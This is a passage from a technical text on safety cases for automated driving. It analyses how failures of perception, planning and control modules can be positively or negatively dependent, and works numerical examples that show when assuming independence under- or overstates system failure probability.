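The limits on the driving system's failure probability rest on the assumption that its modules are associated. An engineer who relies on this assumption in a *safety case*, the documented argument that a vehicle is safe enough for the road, has to justify it. The engineer can point out that the modules face the same weather and light, pass errors on to one another, and share power supplies, clocks and training data.

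### A shared operating condition

Let Z describe the operating condition on a demand, with higher values for worse conditions. The *difficulty function* θ_i(z) is the probability that module i fails when the condition is z, and its average over the conditions in service is p_i. The argument for association has three premises:

1. Given Z, the modules fail independently.
2. No θ_i falls when Z rises.
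3. Z is a single variable or a set of associated variables.

The earlier proof for modules under shared conditions applies here, with failures in place of successes. We can write each failure as a non-decreasing function of Z and independent random noise. Z and the noise together form an associated set, so the failures are associated.

For two modules, premise 1 also gives the size of the dependence. Both fail with probability E[θ_1(Z)θ_2(Z)], so the covariance of their failures is

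c = Cov[θ_1(Z), θ_2(Z)].

Premises 2 and 3 guarantee that c is not negative, but the formula holds without them. If one module fails equally often in all conditions, c is zero, however much the other module's failure rate varies.

Suppose conditions are bad on 1% of demands, and two modules each fail with probability 0.001 in good conditions and 0.3 in bad ones. Each module's overall failure probability is

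0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.00399,

and both fail with probability

0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.3² = 0.000901.

| | Independence product | True failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant pair | 0.0000159 | 0.000901 |
| Chain | 0.00796 | 0.00708 |

The redundant pair fails 57 times as often as it would if the modules failed independently, while assuming independence makes the chain's calculated failure probability about 12% too high. The bad 1% of demands accounts for three quarters of each module's failures and 99.9% of the joint failures. Multiplying the modules' probabilities is exact within each condition, so the error comes from averaging over the conditions before multiplying.

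A developer can forbid operation in the worst conditions, which makes the car safer but does not make the independence assumption much more accurate. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety method behind BMW's first "eyes-off" system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. One of its worked examples is a traffic-jam system that does not activate in rain. If such a rule reduced the share of bad conditions from 1% to 0.1%, the redundant pair in the example above would fail about a tenth as often, with probability 0.000091. Assuming independence would give 0.0000017, which is still 54 times too low.

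### Fog, darkness, rain and glare

Premise 1 often fails when Z is a coarse category. Suppose the bad condition is fog, and each module fails with probability 0.1 in the half that is mist and 0.5 in the half that is dense fog. The average is still 0.3, but both modules fail on 13% of foggy demands instead of 9%, because their failures concentrate in the dense fog. The redundant pair's failure probability rises from 0.0009 to 0.0013.

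In this case the violation strengthens the conclusion. Let Y_i be 1 if module i fails and 0 if it works. Without premise 1, the covariance of two failures has two parts:

c = E{Cov[Y_1, Y_2 | Z]} + Cov[θ_1(Z), θ_2(Z)].

*Comparing Lifetimes of Coherent Systems with Dependent Components Operating in Random Environments* (Hazra and Finkelstein, 2018) considers the same two sources of dependence, one that remains when the environment is fixed and one that comes from sharing a random environment. For two modules, premise 1 can therefore be weakened to require only that their failures have no negative covariance within any condition. With more than two modules, it is enough that their failures are associated within each condition and that a worse condition never makes any coherent system of them less likely to fail.

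An engineer could instead describe the conditions Z in more detail, which makes premise 1 easier to defend but premise 2 harder. In the extreme case, Z is the exact sensor input. A deterministic program either fails on that input or works, so every θ_i is 0 or 1 and premise 1 holds trivially. But premise 2 then requires ranking all possible camera images from easy to hard in an order that suits every module, which nobody can do.

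Some dependence usually remains after a model accounts for the scene at a practical level of detail. In an example from Werling and colleagues, three features of the scene explain about 48% of the variance in the logarithm of a sensor's detection distance. The model treats the rest as independent noise, and premise 1 requires that this be true. They also observe that position and velocity errors in a camera's tracking can stay correlated after the model has accounted for the scene, because the software calculates velocity from successive positions. Brady and Singpurwalla object more generally that models with a hidden common condition assume conditional independence, so they leave out dependence that changes with the condition.

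Premise 2 is plausible for fog, which scatters the light that both a camera and a lidar need. Fog barely affects radar, but the premise allows a difficulty function to stay flat. The premise may fail for darkness, which makes a camera's task harder. A lidar supplies its own light and may work slightly better at night, when no sunlight adds noise to its detector. Suppose half of all demands occur at night, the camera fails with probability 0.0005 by day and 0.0015 by night, and the lidar fails with probability 0.0021 by day and 0.0019 by night. These probabilities average 0.001 for the camera and 0.002 for the lidar, as in the running example, and their covariance is −0.00000005.

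The best reply is to compare the sizes of the two effects. Darkness lowers the joint failure probability by 2.5%, from 0.000002 to 0.00000195. Fog that occurred on one demand in 10,000 and made each sensor fail 10% of the time would raise it by about 0.000001, twenty times the reduction from darkness. The engineer can then defend a positive covariance for this pair, but only by estimating both effects. For sensors with more strongly complementary weaknesses, the covariance may be negative.

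Werling and colleagues point out that rain shortens the distance at which a car detects obstacles and also makes the road slippery, so late detections tend to coincide with long stopping distances. Modelling the two as independent could understate the risk of a collision.

The objection is that the car may respond to the rain. The listed safety mechanisms include slowing down in heavy rain, asking the driver to take over and stopping the car in a controlled way. A car braking at 7 m/s² from 60 km/h stops in about 20 metres. If it slowed to 40 km/h in heavy rain and could still brake at 4 m/s², it would need only about 15 metres. The controller's task would then become harder as the rain increased, until the car slowed down, and easier after that. This resembles the case in which operators give a system extra maintenance in harsh conditions. An engineer can save part of the argument by treating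 rain below and above the threshold for slowing down as separate conditions. Premise 2 may hold within each condition, but the engineer must still calculate the covariance between them.

A camera can fail in glare from a low sun as well as in the dark, so its probability of failure is not monotone in brightness. Replacing brightness with a measure of how far the light is from ideal restores premise 2, provided every module gets worse as that measure increases. Using separate variables for darkness and sun glare breaks premise 3, because the two never occur together and so have a negative covariance. If one module were sensitive only to glare and another only to darkness, their failures would be negatively dependent.

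Traffic data can also violate premise 3. Werling and colleagues analyse a scene in which a stationary vehicle partly blocks the lane. They fit a joint distribution to four features: the vehicle's sideways offset, its angle, how far it intrudes into the lane, and the speed of the automated car. The fitted pairwise correlations among three of these features are 0.24, 0.05 and −0.17. Redefining which end of a scale counts as "worse" cannot make all three positive, because reversing one feature changes the signs of two correlations, so at least one is always negative.

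The figures are illustrative and the correlations are weak, but the proof no longer applies. The modules' failures could still be positively dependent, and an engineer with a fitted distribution can check this by drawing simulated scenes from it and calculating the covariance of the difficulty functions directly.

A safety case based on common conditions should therefore list the conditions, show how they occur together in service, and give evidence of the direction in which each one affects every module. Tests that vary one condition at a time are not enough, as Werling and colleagues show with simulated measurements of detection distance. In 100 runs that changed four factors one at a time, the angle of the blocking vehicle had no significant effect. The effect appeared in 96 runs that covered all 16 combinations of high and low values, because in the simulated data the angle matters only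 when the car is travelling fast. The safety case must also address premise 1, ideally with counts of joint failures within each condition.

### Independent development and dependent failures

Copies of one program fail on the same inputs, so redundancy in software requires different programs. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system acts on a majority vote of their outputs. In the NASA report *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) asked how often such versions would fail together if the teams worked independently.

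They considered a population of programmers who might have written the software. Let θ(x) be the proportion of that population whose programs would give a wrong output on input x. Eckhardt and Lee call this function the intensity of coincident errors, and it is a difficulty function common to all versions. They treat the versions as a random sample from the population. On a fixed input x, two versions therefore fail independently, each with probability θ(x). Averaged over the inputs X in service, one version fails with probability p = E[θ(X)], and both fail with probability

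E[θ(X)²] = p² + Var[θ(X)].

The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if θ(x) is the same for essentially every input. Separate development therefore produces independent failures only when all inputs are equally hard. Even when programs rarely fail, the variance can be much larger than p² if their failures occur on the same difficult inputs. Eckhardt and Lee conclude that the independence model is not conservative for the patterns of coincident errors that seem reasonable to expect.

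The result is a special case of the common-condition argument in which Z is θ(X). Premise 1 holds because the versions are selected independently. Premises 2 and 3 hold automatically because θ(X) is a single variable and every version's failure probability rises with it. If the teams used different methods and so had different difficulty functions, a covariance would replace the variance. Littlewood and Miller showed that this covariance can be negative.

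Eckhardt and Lee also asked whether adding versions always helps. Suppose versions fail with probability 0.6 on a hard 1% of inputs and with probability 0.001 on the rest. Their formula for majority voting gives:

| Number of versions | Failure probability assuming independence | Average failure probability in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00699 | 0.00699 |
| 3 | 0.000146 | 0.00648 |
| 5 | 0.0000034 | 0.00683 |
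| 7 | 0.00000008 | 0.00710 |

Three versions are slightly better than one, but seven are worse. Most versions fail on the hard inputs, so adding versions makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong on them. If each version failed on the hard inputs with probability 0.3, adding versions would always help, but three would still fail about 45 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

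These are averages over all the versions that the teams might have written. A particular program either fails on a given input or does not, and two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs. Eckhardt and Lee defend using averages by comparing software with hardware, where engineers usually predict the reliability of one device from tests on others of its type. The comparison is weaker for a car maker that installs the same two programs in every vehicle, because a worse-than-average pair would affect the whole fleet. In their later review, *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence that diverse versions improve reliability to some extent, but no agreement about how much. They add that the reliability of a particular diverse system remains difficult to evaluate.

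Werling and colleagues propose training the camera, lidar and radar networks on independently collected datasets to make simultaneous failures less likely. This removes accidental similarities, such as a labelling mistake that more than one network learned from, but a pedestrian half hidden behind a van is still harder to detect than one in the open. Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning therefore applies almost unchanged to two camera networks, with training runs in place of programmers. To argue for positive dependence between a camera and a lidar, the engineer also has to show that broadly the same scenes are hard for both.

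*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which testing makes individual versions more reliable but may make them less diverse. If two teams use the same test suite, for instance, each removes the faults that the suite reveals, and both versions' remaining failures occur only on inputs that the suite missed. A safety case should therefore record how the teams tested their modules as well as how they built them. To claim positive dependence for a particular pair, it should also compare the two modules' failure rates across the same classes of input.

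### Errors that pass from one module to the next

A perception error can make a planning error more likely even if weather, light and all other conditions are constant. Let a be the probability that the planner fails when perception has failed, and b the probability that it fails when perception has worked. If p_1 is the failure probability of perception, the definition of covariance gives

c = p_1(1 − p_1)(a − b).

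Positive dependence between the two modules therefore requires only that a is at least b.

The argument extends to a sequence such as perception, planning and control. Suppose each module's failure probability, given the states of all earlier modules, never falls when one more of those modules fails. Let module i fail when U_i, an independent random number uniform between 0 and 1, is at or below that probability. Working through the modules in order, we can write each failure as a non-decreasing function of the independent variables −U_1, …, −U_n, so the failures are associated. The proof still works if each probability also depends on Z and never falls when Z rises, provided premise 3 holds. The argument then covers propagation and common conditions acting together, and the engineer no longer needs premise 1 in its original form.

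The model in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* assumes this ordering. It simulates a car that moves between open road and intersections, at high or low speed, and sometimes meets hazards that require braking. In one study, the driving policy fails twice as often after a late detection as after a timely one. In another, it fails only after a late detection. A further study varies several rates at once but keeps the policy's failure rate after a perception failure at least as high as its rate after a timely detection.

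The modellers chose these rates, so the results are not evidence that a exceeds b. They used recordings of human drivers to estimate how often the car moves between driving situations, but had no suitable data on accident rates after timely and late detections. In their conclusion, they also give a common-condition reason for dependence, which is that an especially hazardous environment may also be especially challenging for perception.

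The simulations show when the ordering matters. In five experiments of the last study, perception failed with probability 0.0001 and the policy failed at a rate of 0.00001 after a timely detection. Raising the policy's failure rate after a perception failure from 0.00001 to 0.001 barely changed the probability of an accident. If we treat the rates as probabilities per demand, this is because the two failures occur together with probability at most 0.0001 × 0.001 = 0.0000001, while the policy fails after a timely detection with probability about 0.00001, a hundred times as often.

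The joint failure probability is still 99 times what it would be if the failures were independent. This would matter in a design that relied on the planner to recover from late detections and had some other protection against ordinary planning errors. Those ordinary errors dominate the study's own example, so it provides little evidence about such a design.

Whether a exceeds b depends on the planner's specification. In the running example, the planner has to find a sensible path only for the road that the sensors report. A missed object may make that task easier, because the planner has one fewer obstacle to avoid. In that case a could be smaller than b.

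The best reply is that some perception errors plausibly make the planner fail more often by its own specification. A late detection leaves less time and distance for a safe manoeuvre, and an object that jumps between positions can make the planner switch repeatedly between plans. An engineer could instead judge the planner's path against the real road, which would raise *a* to nearly 1. But then nearly every missed pedestrian would count as two module failures, so *p_2* would also rise.

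A safety case that uses propagation must first settle the specifications and then support the comparison with tests. Ordinary driving can provide b, but estimating a takes longer, because at a perception failure probability of 0.0001 the planner would face only 1,000 perception failures in ten million demands. Engineers can get a faster estimate of a by *error injection*, which means deliberately corrupting the planner's input. Werling and colleagues do this in simulation by adding errors to the true scene, drawn from their statistical models of perception and control. The estimate of a may be far off if the injected errors are milder than real ones or omit a type of error that confuses the planner.

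### Shared causes inside and outside the vehicle

The earlier argument about two computers with one power supply required only that the causes of failure are associated and that no fault improves any module. The same reasoning applies to a shared clock, because an error in its time stamps can make both camera and lidar software misplace a moving object. It also applies to calibration errors, which are easy to overlook when the sensors are different.

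Werling and colleagues describe a design with separate camera, lidar and radar channels, each of which checks whether the car is keeping a safe distance. All three use the car's own speed, and their example ignores errors in that speed for simplicity. Measuring speed requires an accurate value for the wheel diameter, which is least certain just after the car starts. Suppose the software sets the diameter 5% too low. At 60 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs 19.8 metres to stop, but every channel would calculate 17.9 metres. Unless the safety margins covered the difference, all three would react almost two metres late.

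An error like this creates dependence only if it varies between demands. If every car always had the same wrong diameter, the error would raise each p_i without necessarily adding any covariance. If the error affects only some cars or journeys, then for a demand drawn from the whole fleet, it is more likely that either all three channels are impaired or none are.

Training data has a slightly different effect because it is fixed once the software is released. If two networks learned from the same recorded drives, and none included an overturned lorry, both may fail whenever they meet one. The gap in the data is constant, but only some demands expose it, so it appears as variation in the difficulty functions. Werling and colleagues' separate datasets help only if the second contains what the first missed. Werling and colleagues also examine the tools used for training and evaluation, since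 an error in a common tool could affect every channel.

Their examples of common factors show how little a change of sensor may achieve:

- **Redundant sensors.** Lidar and radar algorithms sometimes struggle to tell a stationary object from the background, so both are more likely to miss the same one.
- **A fail-safe design.** A car detects a failure in its steering control and brakes to a safe stop. If a slippery road caused the steering failure, it also weakens the braking.
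- **Layers of protection.** Trucks can be hard to track because of their length, and a collision with a truck may injure people differently from one with a car. The chance of a tracking error and the severity of the resulting crash are therefore dependent.

The case of stationary objects casts doubt on a calculation that Werling and colleagues offer as a first analysis. In 1,000 hypothetical encounters with pedestrians, three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. Because the sensors work on different physical principles, Werling and colleagues assume that they fail independently and calculate a failure probability of 0.000011 for two-out-of-three voting. Showing the same figure by testing the voting system directly would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure. If a shared cause made two of the sensors miss the same pedestrian in one encounter in 10,000, voting would fail at least nine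 times as often as estimated, yet 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of containing no such event. The different sensing principles are a reason to expect fewer joint failures, but the test results provide almost no further evidence for this.

Their fuller method separates the data by cause. For the scene with a stationary vehicle in the lane, they estimate each sensor's failure probability from stationary objects only, so the difference between moving and stationary objects no longer creates dependence. Other differences remain, so their model lets the detection distances of all three sensors depend on the vehicle's angle and offset and on the car's speed. They also advise keeping a factor that weakly affects several sensors, because it may still change the risk of the whole system.

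For shared causes, the safety case needs an inventory of everything the modules have in common, from power and clocks to maps, speed signals, datasets and labelling tools. For each item, the safety case should state how a fault would affect every module. The argument for association fails if a fault can help one module while harming another, for example if shutting down the camera software frees computing time that improves lidar detection. Claiming independence is harder, because the inventory must then be complete and each item must affect at most one module.

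None of this determines how large the dependence is. The *beta-factor model*, a common tool in reliability engineering, assumes that a fixed share β of each module's failures comes from causes that disable all the redundant modules at once. For two modules that each fail with probability 0.001, a β of 1% has almost the same effect as the correlation of 0.01 considered earlier, and a β of 10% gives the redundant pair a failure probability of 0.0001. Werling and colleagues mention the model as an alternative to their own but warn that such parameters are hard to estimate from rare failures.

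## Negative dependence, cancelling errors and failures between modules

The arguments for positive dependence all rest on assumptions that can be false, such as the assumption that no module improves when conditions get worse. If two modules have opposite weaknesses, their failures may coincide less often than independence predicts, and both errors in the independence products then reverse. Some apparent cases of negative dependence come only from how engineers define or record failures. A system can also fail when every module meets its specification, and then even the sum of the p_i is not a safe upper bound on the system's failure probability.

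### Negative association

Joag-Dev and Proschan (1983), in *Negative Association of Random Variables with Applications*, call random variables X_1, …, X_n *negatively associated* if

Cov[f(X_i, i in A), g(X_j, j in B)] ≤ 0

for every two non-decreasing functions f and g and every two sets A and B that have no variable in common. Association needs no such restriction on the sets. Here it is essential, because a variable's covariance with itself is its variance, which is never negative. For two modules that either work or fail, Dubhashi (1996), in *Negative Dependence Through the FKG Inequality*, shows that negative association is the same as negative correlation, so it reduces to c ≤ 0.

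Let Y_i be 1 if module i fails and 0 if it works, and suppose the Y_i are negatively associated. Taking f = Y_1 and g = Y_2Y_3…Y_n gives

P(all modules fail) ≤ p_1 × P(modules 2 to n all fail).

Repeating this step for the remaining modules gives P(all fail) ≤ ∏p_i, and the same argument for successes gives P(all work) ≤ ∏(1 − p_i). Assuming independence is therefore conservative for a redundant set and anti-conservative for a chain. The chain's error is tiny when the modules are reliable, because its failure probability is at most Σp_i.

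Negative association also gives a simple upper limit on the failure probability of any coherent system. To calculate it, one multiplies the p_i within each minimal cut and adds the products. In the small driving system, the limit is 0.000002 + 0.0001 + 0.00001 = 0.000112, which matches the engineer's original estimate to within about one part in 100,000.

Engineers can sometimes build negative dependence into a design. Suppose a car cleans its camera, lidar and radar one at a time, and each is out of service for cleaning on 1% of demands. No two are ever out for cleaning together, whereas a given pair would be out together on one demand in 10,000 if the cleanings were independent. If each sensor also has independent faults of its own on 0.1% of demands, the three remain negatively associated. A given pair then fails together with probability 0.000021. Multiplying the two sensors' failure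 probabilities gives 0.000121, almost six times the true value.

Such a schedule does not rule out dirt blocking all three sensors before their turn comes. In the driving system, negative dependence could lower the true failure probability by at most 0.000002, or about 2% of the estimate. But if an engineer claims negative dependence and the sensors' failures are actually positively dependent, the system could fail about ten times as often as estimated.

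### Modules with opposite weaknesses

In Eckhardt and Lee's model of independent software teams, all teams share one difficulty function, which rules out negative dependence. Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) lets the teams use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing regimes. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A(x) or θ_B(x), and the covariance of the two failures, Cov[θ_A(X), θ_B(X)], is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other.

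For example, suppose half of all demands occur by day and half at night. Module A fails on 2% of daytime demands and never at night, and module B fails on 2% of night-time demands and never by day. Each fails on 1% of demands overall.

| | Independence product | True failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant pair | 0.0001 | 0 |
| Chain | 0.0199 | 0.02 |

The product is conservative for the redundant pair and slightly anti-conservative for the chain, as negative association requires.

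Different methods help a redundant pair even when the covariance is positive. Since (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative,

E[θ_Aθ_B] ≤ ½(E[θ_A²] + E[θ_B²]).

The left side is the probability that two programs, one from each method, both fail. The right side is the average of that probability for a pair built with only the first method and a pair built with only the second. A mixed pair is therefore at least as good, on average, as a pair whose shared method was chosen by tossing a coin. A developer who knows which method is better may still do best by using it for both programs.

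Majority voting has no such guarantee. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for the best mix of methods in two-out-of-three systems, and a small example shows why. Suppose there are three kinds of hard input, each making up 1% of demands. Programs from method A always fail on kinds 1 and 2, those from B on kinds 2 and 3, and those from C on kinds 1 and 3. Voting among three programs from the same method fails on 2% of demands, but with one program from each method, two of the three fail on every hard input, so voting fails on 3%.

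*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) extends the model to hardware of different types that operates in varying environments. Littlewood's worked example uses hypothetical data from 20 demands on a system with two components of type A and two of type B. He groups the demands into five environments, estimates each type's failure probability in each environment, and averages over the environments. The averages are 0.18 for type A and 0.16 for type B. If failures were independent, one component of each type would fail together with probability 0.0288, but the estimate is 0.0656. The corresponding estimates are 0.0906 for two components of type A and 0.0756 for two of type B, so mixing the types helps, but assuming independence is still anti-conservative.

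Littlewood's estimates include a correction for scarce data, which pulls failure rates towards one half and gives the four environments with only one demand each a combined weight of 32%, instead of the 20% observed. The covariance is positive even without the correction. The raw proportions give failure probabilities of 0.1 and 0.075 for the two types, and a joint failure probability of 0.025, which is higher than their product of 0.0075. No component failed on 16 of the 20 demands. When a large share of demands is easy for both types, the covariance is positive unless their weaknesses hardly overlap. Littlewood expects negatively correlated failures to be very rare in practice.

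If an engineer could justify negative covariance, the product of the two modules' failure probabilities would be a conservative limit for a redundant pair, but Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify it in a real application at the time of their review. They report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in one programming experiment and a negative correlation in another. The negative result came from a rather contrived experiment with deliberately planted errors, and the calculation needed 13 programs written by one method and 29 by the other, far more than the one or two a car maker has.

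Littlewood and colleagues still recommend looking for methods with opposite strengths. If one version's method works best on one class of demands, the other version should use a method that works best on the rest. But developers seldom know these strengths, and what they do know usually concerns how often people make mistakes, which may differ from how often those mistakes cause failures in service.

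### Camera, lidar and radar

Different sensors are a more promising source of negative dependence than different programmers, because many of their weaknesses have physical causes. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* classifies camera, lidar and radar faults by origin. Glare and low sun affect cameras, while lidar does not depend on ambient light. Lidar performs poorly on surfaces that absorb its laser pulses and when other lidars interfere with it. Radar works well in poor visibility, but strongly reflective surroundings produce clutter and false targets.

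The covariance is negative only if these weaknesses overlap very little. Suppose glare occurs on 1% of demands and makes the camera fail on 10% of them, while light-absorbing objects appear on a different 1% and make the lidar fail equally often. If the sensors never fail otherwise, each fails with probability 0.001 and they never fail together. But if each sensor also fails on 0.1% of the demands where the other's bad condition occurs, both fail together on two demands in a million. That is about twice the rate independence would predict, so the dependence is positive.

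Some conditions affect all three sensors. The taxonomy lists raindrops and condensation on camera lenses; dirt, mud and ice on lidar windows; and contamination of the radome, the cover over a radar antenna. In the invented figures below, each sensor has its own bad condition, and wet snow occasionally covers all three. Given the condition, the sensors fail independently.

| Condition | Share of demands | Camera fails | Lidar fails | Radar fails |
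|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 1% | 10% | Never | Never |
| Light-absorbing object | 1% | Never | 10% | Never |
| Strong radar reflections | 1% | Never | Never | 10% |
| Wet snow on the sensors | 0.01% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Everything else | 96.99% | Never | Never | Never |

Each sensor fails with probability 0.00101. Any two fail together with probability 0.00000100, just below the 0.00000102 expected under independence, so every pairwise correlation is slightly negative. But all three fail together with probability 10⁻⁷, about 97 times the product of their individual probabilities. Snow, which is present on one demand in 10,000, causes all of these triple failures. An engineer who measured only the pairs would wrongly conclude that the product is conservative for all three sensors. Dubhashi's equivalence between negative correlation and negative association holds for two modules but not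 for these three.

Redundant channels can also share faults in the software that processes their sensor data. Littlewood and colleagues discuss *functional diversity*, in which the channels measure different physical quantities. They argue that this is a sound way to reduce correlation between physical sensor failures, but the argument does not extend to design faults in the software. Any claim that those faults have low correlation needs separate evidence.

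Sensors that detect different things may also not be redundant for a given task. Lidar and radar cannot detect the colour of a traffic light, so they fail on every demand for that task and the camera has no backup. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, allow for this by scoring how much each sensor contributes to each capability under given conditions. They combine the scores q_i with the formula 1 − ∏(1 − q_i), which has the same form as the probability that at least one of several independent sensors works. They state that the formula is an engineering rule for diminishing returns, not a probability model, and that correlated degradation needs separate modelling. Subtracting the combined score from 1 therefore does not give the probability that all the sensors fail.

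### Failures that exclude each other by definition

Suppose a planner's specification applies only when its input is correct. By this definition, the planner cannot fail on a demand where perception has failed, so the two failures exclude each other and their covariance is negative. Let perception fail on 1% of demands and the planner on 2% of demands with correct input. The chain then fails with probability

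0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0298.

Over all demands, the planner fails with probability 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198. Using this figure in the independence product gives 1 − 0.99 × 0.9802 = 0.0296, which is slightly anti-conservative. Using the planner's 2% failure rate on correct input instead gives 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.0298. This is exact without assuming independence, because it multiplies the probability that perception works by the probability that the planner works given that perception does. The engineer only needs to know which of the two planner figures a test report contains.

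This definition is harmless for a chain but misleading for redundancy. If someone proposed the planner as a backup for perception, the joint failure probability would be zero by definition, even if the car hit every pedestrian that perception missed. An accident database that assigns each accident to a single primary cause has the same defect, because it never shows two modules failing together, even when they did.

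Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, avoid the problem by giving the driving policy one failure rate after a timely detection and another after a late one. In one simulation, with perfect perception and a policy failure rate of 10⁻⁵, the probability of an accident within 9,100 hours of driving exceeds 3%. In another, the policy fails only after late detections, at a rate of 10⁻³, and perception overlooks one hazard in 10,000. Serious and minor accidents then each have a probability of around 0.01%. If the definition of a policy failure excluded cases where perception had failed, none of the accidents in the second simulation would be attributed to the policy.

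### Logs that keep only failures

As in the earlier camera and lidar example, independent failures can look negatively dependent in a log that leaves out demands on which every module worked. If two modules fail independently on 10% of demands each, the log contains only the 19% of demands on which at least one fails. Both fail in 5.3% of its entries, whereas independence within the log would predict 27.7%.

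A log of this kind shows negative dependence whatever the truth. Let u be the probability that at least one module fails. The covariance within the log is

−P(only module 1 fails) × P(only module 2 fails) / u²,

which can never be positive. If the two modules really fail together on 5% of demands, five times as often as independence predicts, they still fail together in only 33% of log entries, against a prediction of 44%. A car that uploads recordings only after a failure produces exactly this sort of data.

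The engineer can correct this by counting all the demands. If the 19% came from 1,000 demands, the log has 190 entries, of which 10 are joint failures. Dividing by 1,000 instead of 190 gives a joint failure probability of 1%, which is what independence predicts. The engineer needs only the number of uneventful demands, not full recordings of them, but has to be sure that the car logs every failure of either module, including those that the other module covered.

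### Errors that cancel or add

So far every system has been coherent, meaning that repairing a module never makes the system worse. This may not hold when errors have a direction. Suppose a car should stop 1.5 metres behind a stationary vehicle. Let e_1 be how far, in metres, perception overestimates the gap, and e_2 how far past the planned point the controller stops the car. The car hits the vehicle if e_1 + e_2 exceeds 1.5.

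If perception overestimates the gap by 2 metres and the controller stops 2 metres early, the errors cancel and the car stops in the right place. Both modules are wrong, but repairing only the controller would cause a collision. The errors can cancel like this if engineers tune a controller on the road until the car behaves well, because the tuning may compensate for a perception error that nobody has noticed. A later update that corrects only one of the errors would make the car stop in the wrong place.

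Errors in the same direction are more dangerous, because two acceptable errors can add up to an unacceptable one. Suppose each module's specification allows an error of up to 1 metre either way, and the two errors are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. Each module then violates its specification with probability 0.00086. The probability of a collision depends strongly on the correlation between the errors:

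| Correlation between the errors | Collision probability |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.0000003 |
| 0 | 0.00020 |
| 0.5 | 0.00195 |

The variance of e_1 + e_2 is the sum of the two variances plus twice their covariance, so positive correlation makes large total errors more likely and raises this system's failure probability. This happens even though an engineer would naturally draw perception and control as a chain, since a correct stop needs both. With a correlation of 0.5, the collision probability exceeds 0.00172, the sum of the two module failure probabilities, which is an upper limit for any true chain.

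The sum is not an upper limit because the car can crash while both modules meet their specifications, for instance when each error is 0.8 metres. If the car instead aims to stop farther back, 2 metres behind the vehicle, a collision requires at least one module to violate its specification with an error above 1 metre. The sum of 0.00172 is then an upper limit again, whatever the correlation. More generally, an engineer can treat modules with signed errors as a chain if the system tolerates every combination of errors that the specifications allow.

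### Accidents between modules

Specifications may leave a gap unrelated to adding distances. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, found an example in OpenPilot, Comma AI's open-source driver-assistance system for motorways. They ran the 2019 version in a simulator with five other vehicles, varying the weather and the other drivers' behaviour. They counted a simulation as a failure if the car came within 0.1 seconds of a collision, and estimated about one failure per 10,000 simulations, or one per 1,250 miles.

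The failures fell into four groups, defined by the weather (direct sunlight or rain) and the difference between the vehicles' speeds (small or large). Perception became very uncertain about the vehicles ahead and the lane boundaries, so it at first appeared to be the cause. In one crash, low sun blinded the camera, and the perception software correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car in front. But its best estimate of that position had also moved well forward. The planner chose a path that was safe for the estimated position but made too little allowance for the uncertainty, and the vehicle accelerated into the car.

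Norden and colleagues conclude that neither module failed catastrophically and that nobody could find this type of failure by investigating either module alone. The second claim is a little too strong, because an engineer who thought of the problem could feed the planner highly uncertain positions and watch what it did. Whether a module failed also depends on the specifications. This crash would be a planner failure if the planner had to keep clear of every position the other car might plausibly occupy, and a perception failure if perception had to locate the car to within a metre. Without either requirement, both modules could pass their tests and the crash would not count towards either module's p_i.

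The experiment is limited evidence about real cars, even those from 2019. The simulator had no radar, which most cars with OpenPilot used to help detect vehicles, and the tests left out the system that disengages when the driver stops paying attention. Norden and colleagues accept that radar might have prevented some of the crashes. But the mechanism can arise wherever a planner treats an uncertain estimate as reliable.

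An engineer can allow for such accidents with one more term. If q_j is the probability that all the modules in minimal cut j fail, then

P(system fails) ≤ Σq_j + r,

where r is the probability that the system fails although no minimal cut has failed completely. For a coherent system whose specifications have no gaps, r is zero. Otherwise, no amount of separate module testing can reveal it. Showing with 95% confidence that r is at most 0.00001 would take about 300,000 demands on the complete system without such an accident.

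Simulation can reduce that number. Norden and colleagues repeatedly discarded the safest simulations and varied the more dangerous ones, then trained a generative model on the failures they found to generate more. For rare events, ordinary random sampling would have needed about a hundred times as many simulations for the same precision. The modules have to run together in these simulations, with the planner receiving perception's real output, including its uncertainty. The estimate also depends on how well the simulator reproduces the car's sensors and the traffic and weather it will meet on the road.

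## Dependence over time: one failure against several in a row

A camera that takes 20 frames per second takes 40 frames during a two-second approach to a pedestrian. Counting the whole approach as one demand hides how the detector's errors fall across those frames. An engineer can instead treat each frame as a module that fails if the detector's output on it is wrong. The frames form a chain if any single wrong output causes a hazard, and a redundant set if the hazard requires wrong outputs on several frames in a row. When errors persist from one frame to the next, assuming independence for the same detector is conservative for the chain and anti-conservative for the redundant set.

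### Five frames

Suppose a detector misses an object in 10% of frames, and after a miss the next frame is also a miss with probability 0.8. Suppose also that each frame depends only on the one before it, so the sequence is a *Markov chain*. In the long run, the detector switches from hit to miss as often as it switches back, so a miss follows a hit with probability 0.1 × 0.2 / 0.9 ≈ 0.022. The probability of five misses in a row is then 0.1 × 0.8⁴, and the probability of at least one miss in five consecutive frames is 1 − 0.9 × 0.978⁴.

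| | Independence product | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| All five frames are misses | 0.00001 | 0.041 |
| At least one of the five is a miss | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Five frames contain half a miss on average in both columns. With persistence, the misses come in fewer, longer runs, averaging five frames instead of 1.1.

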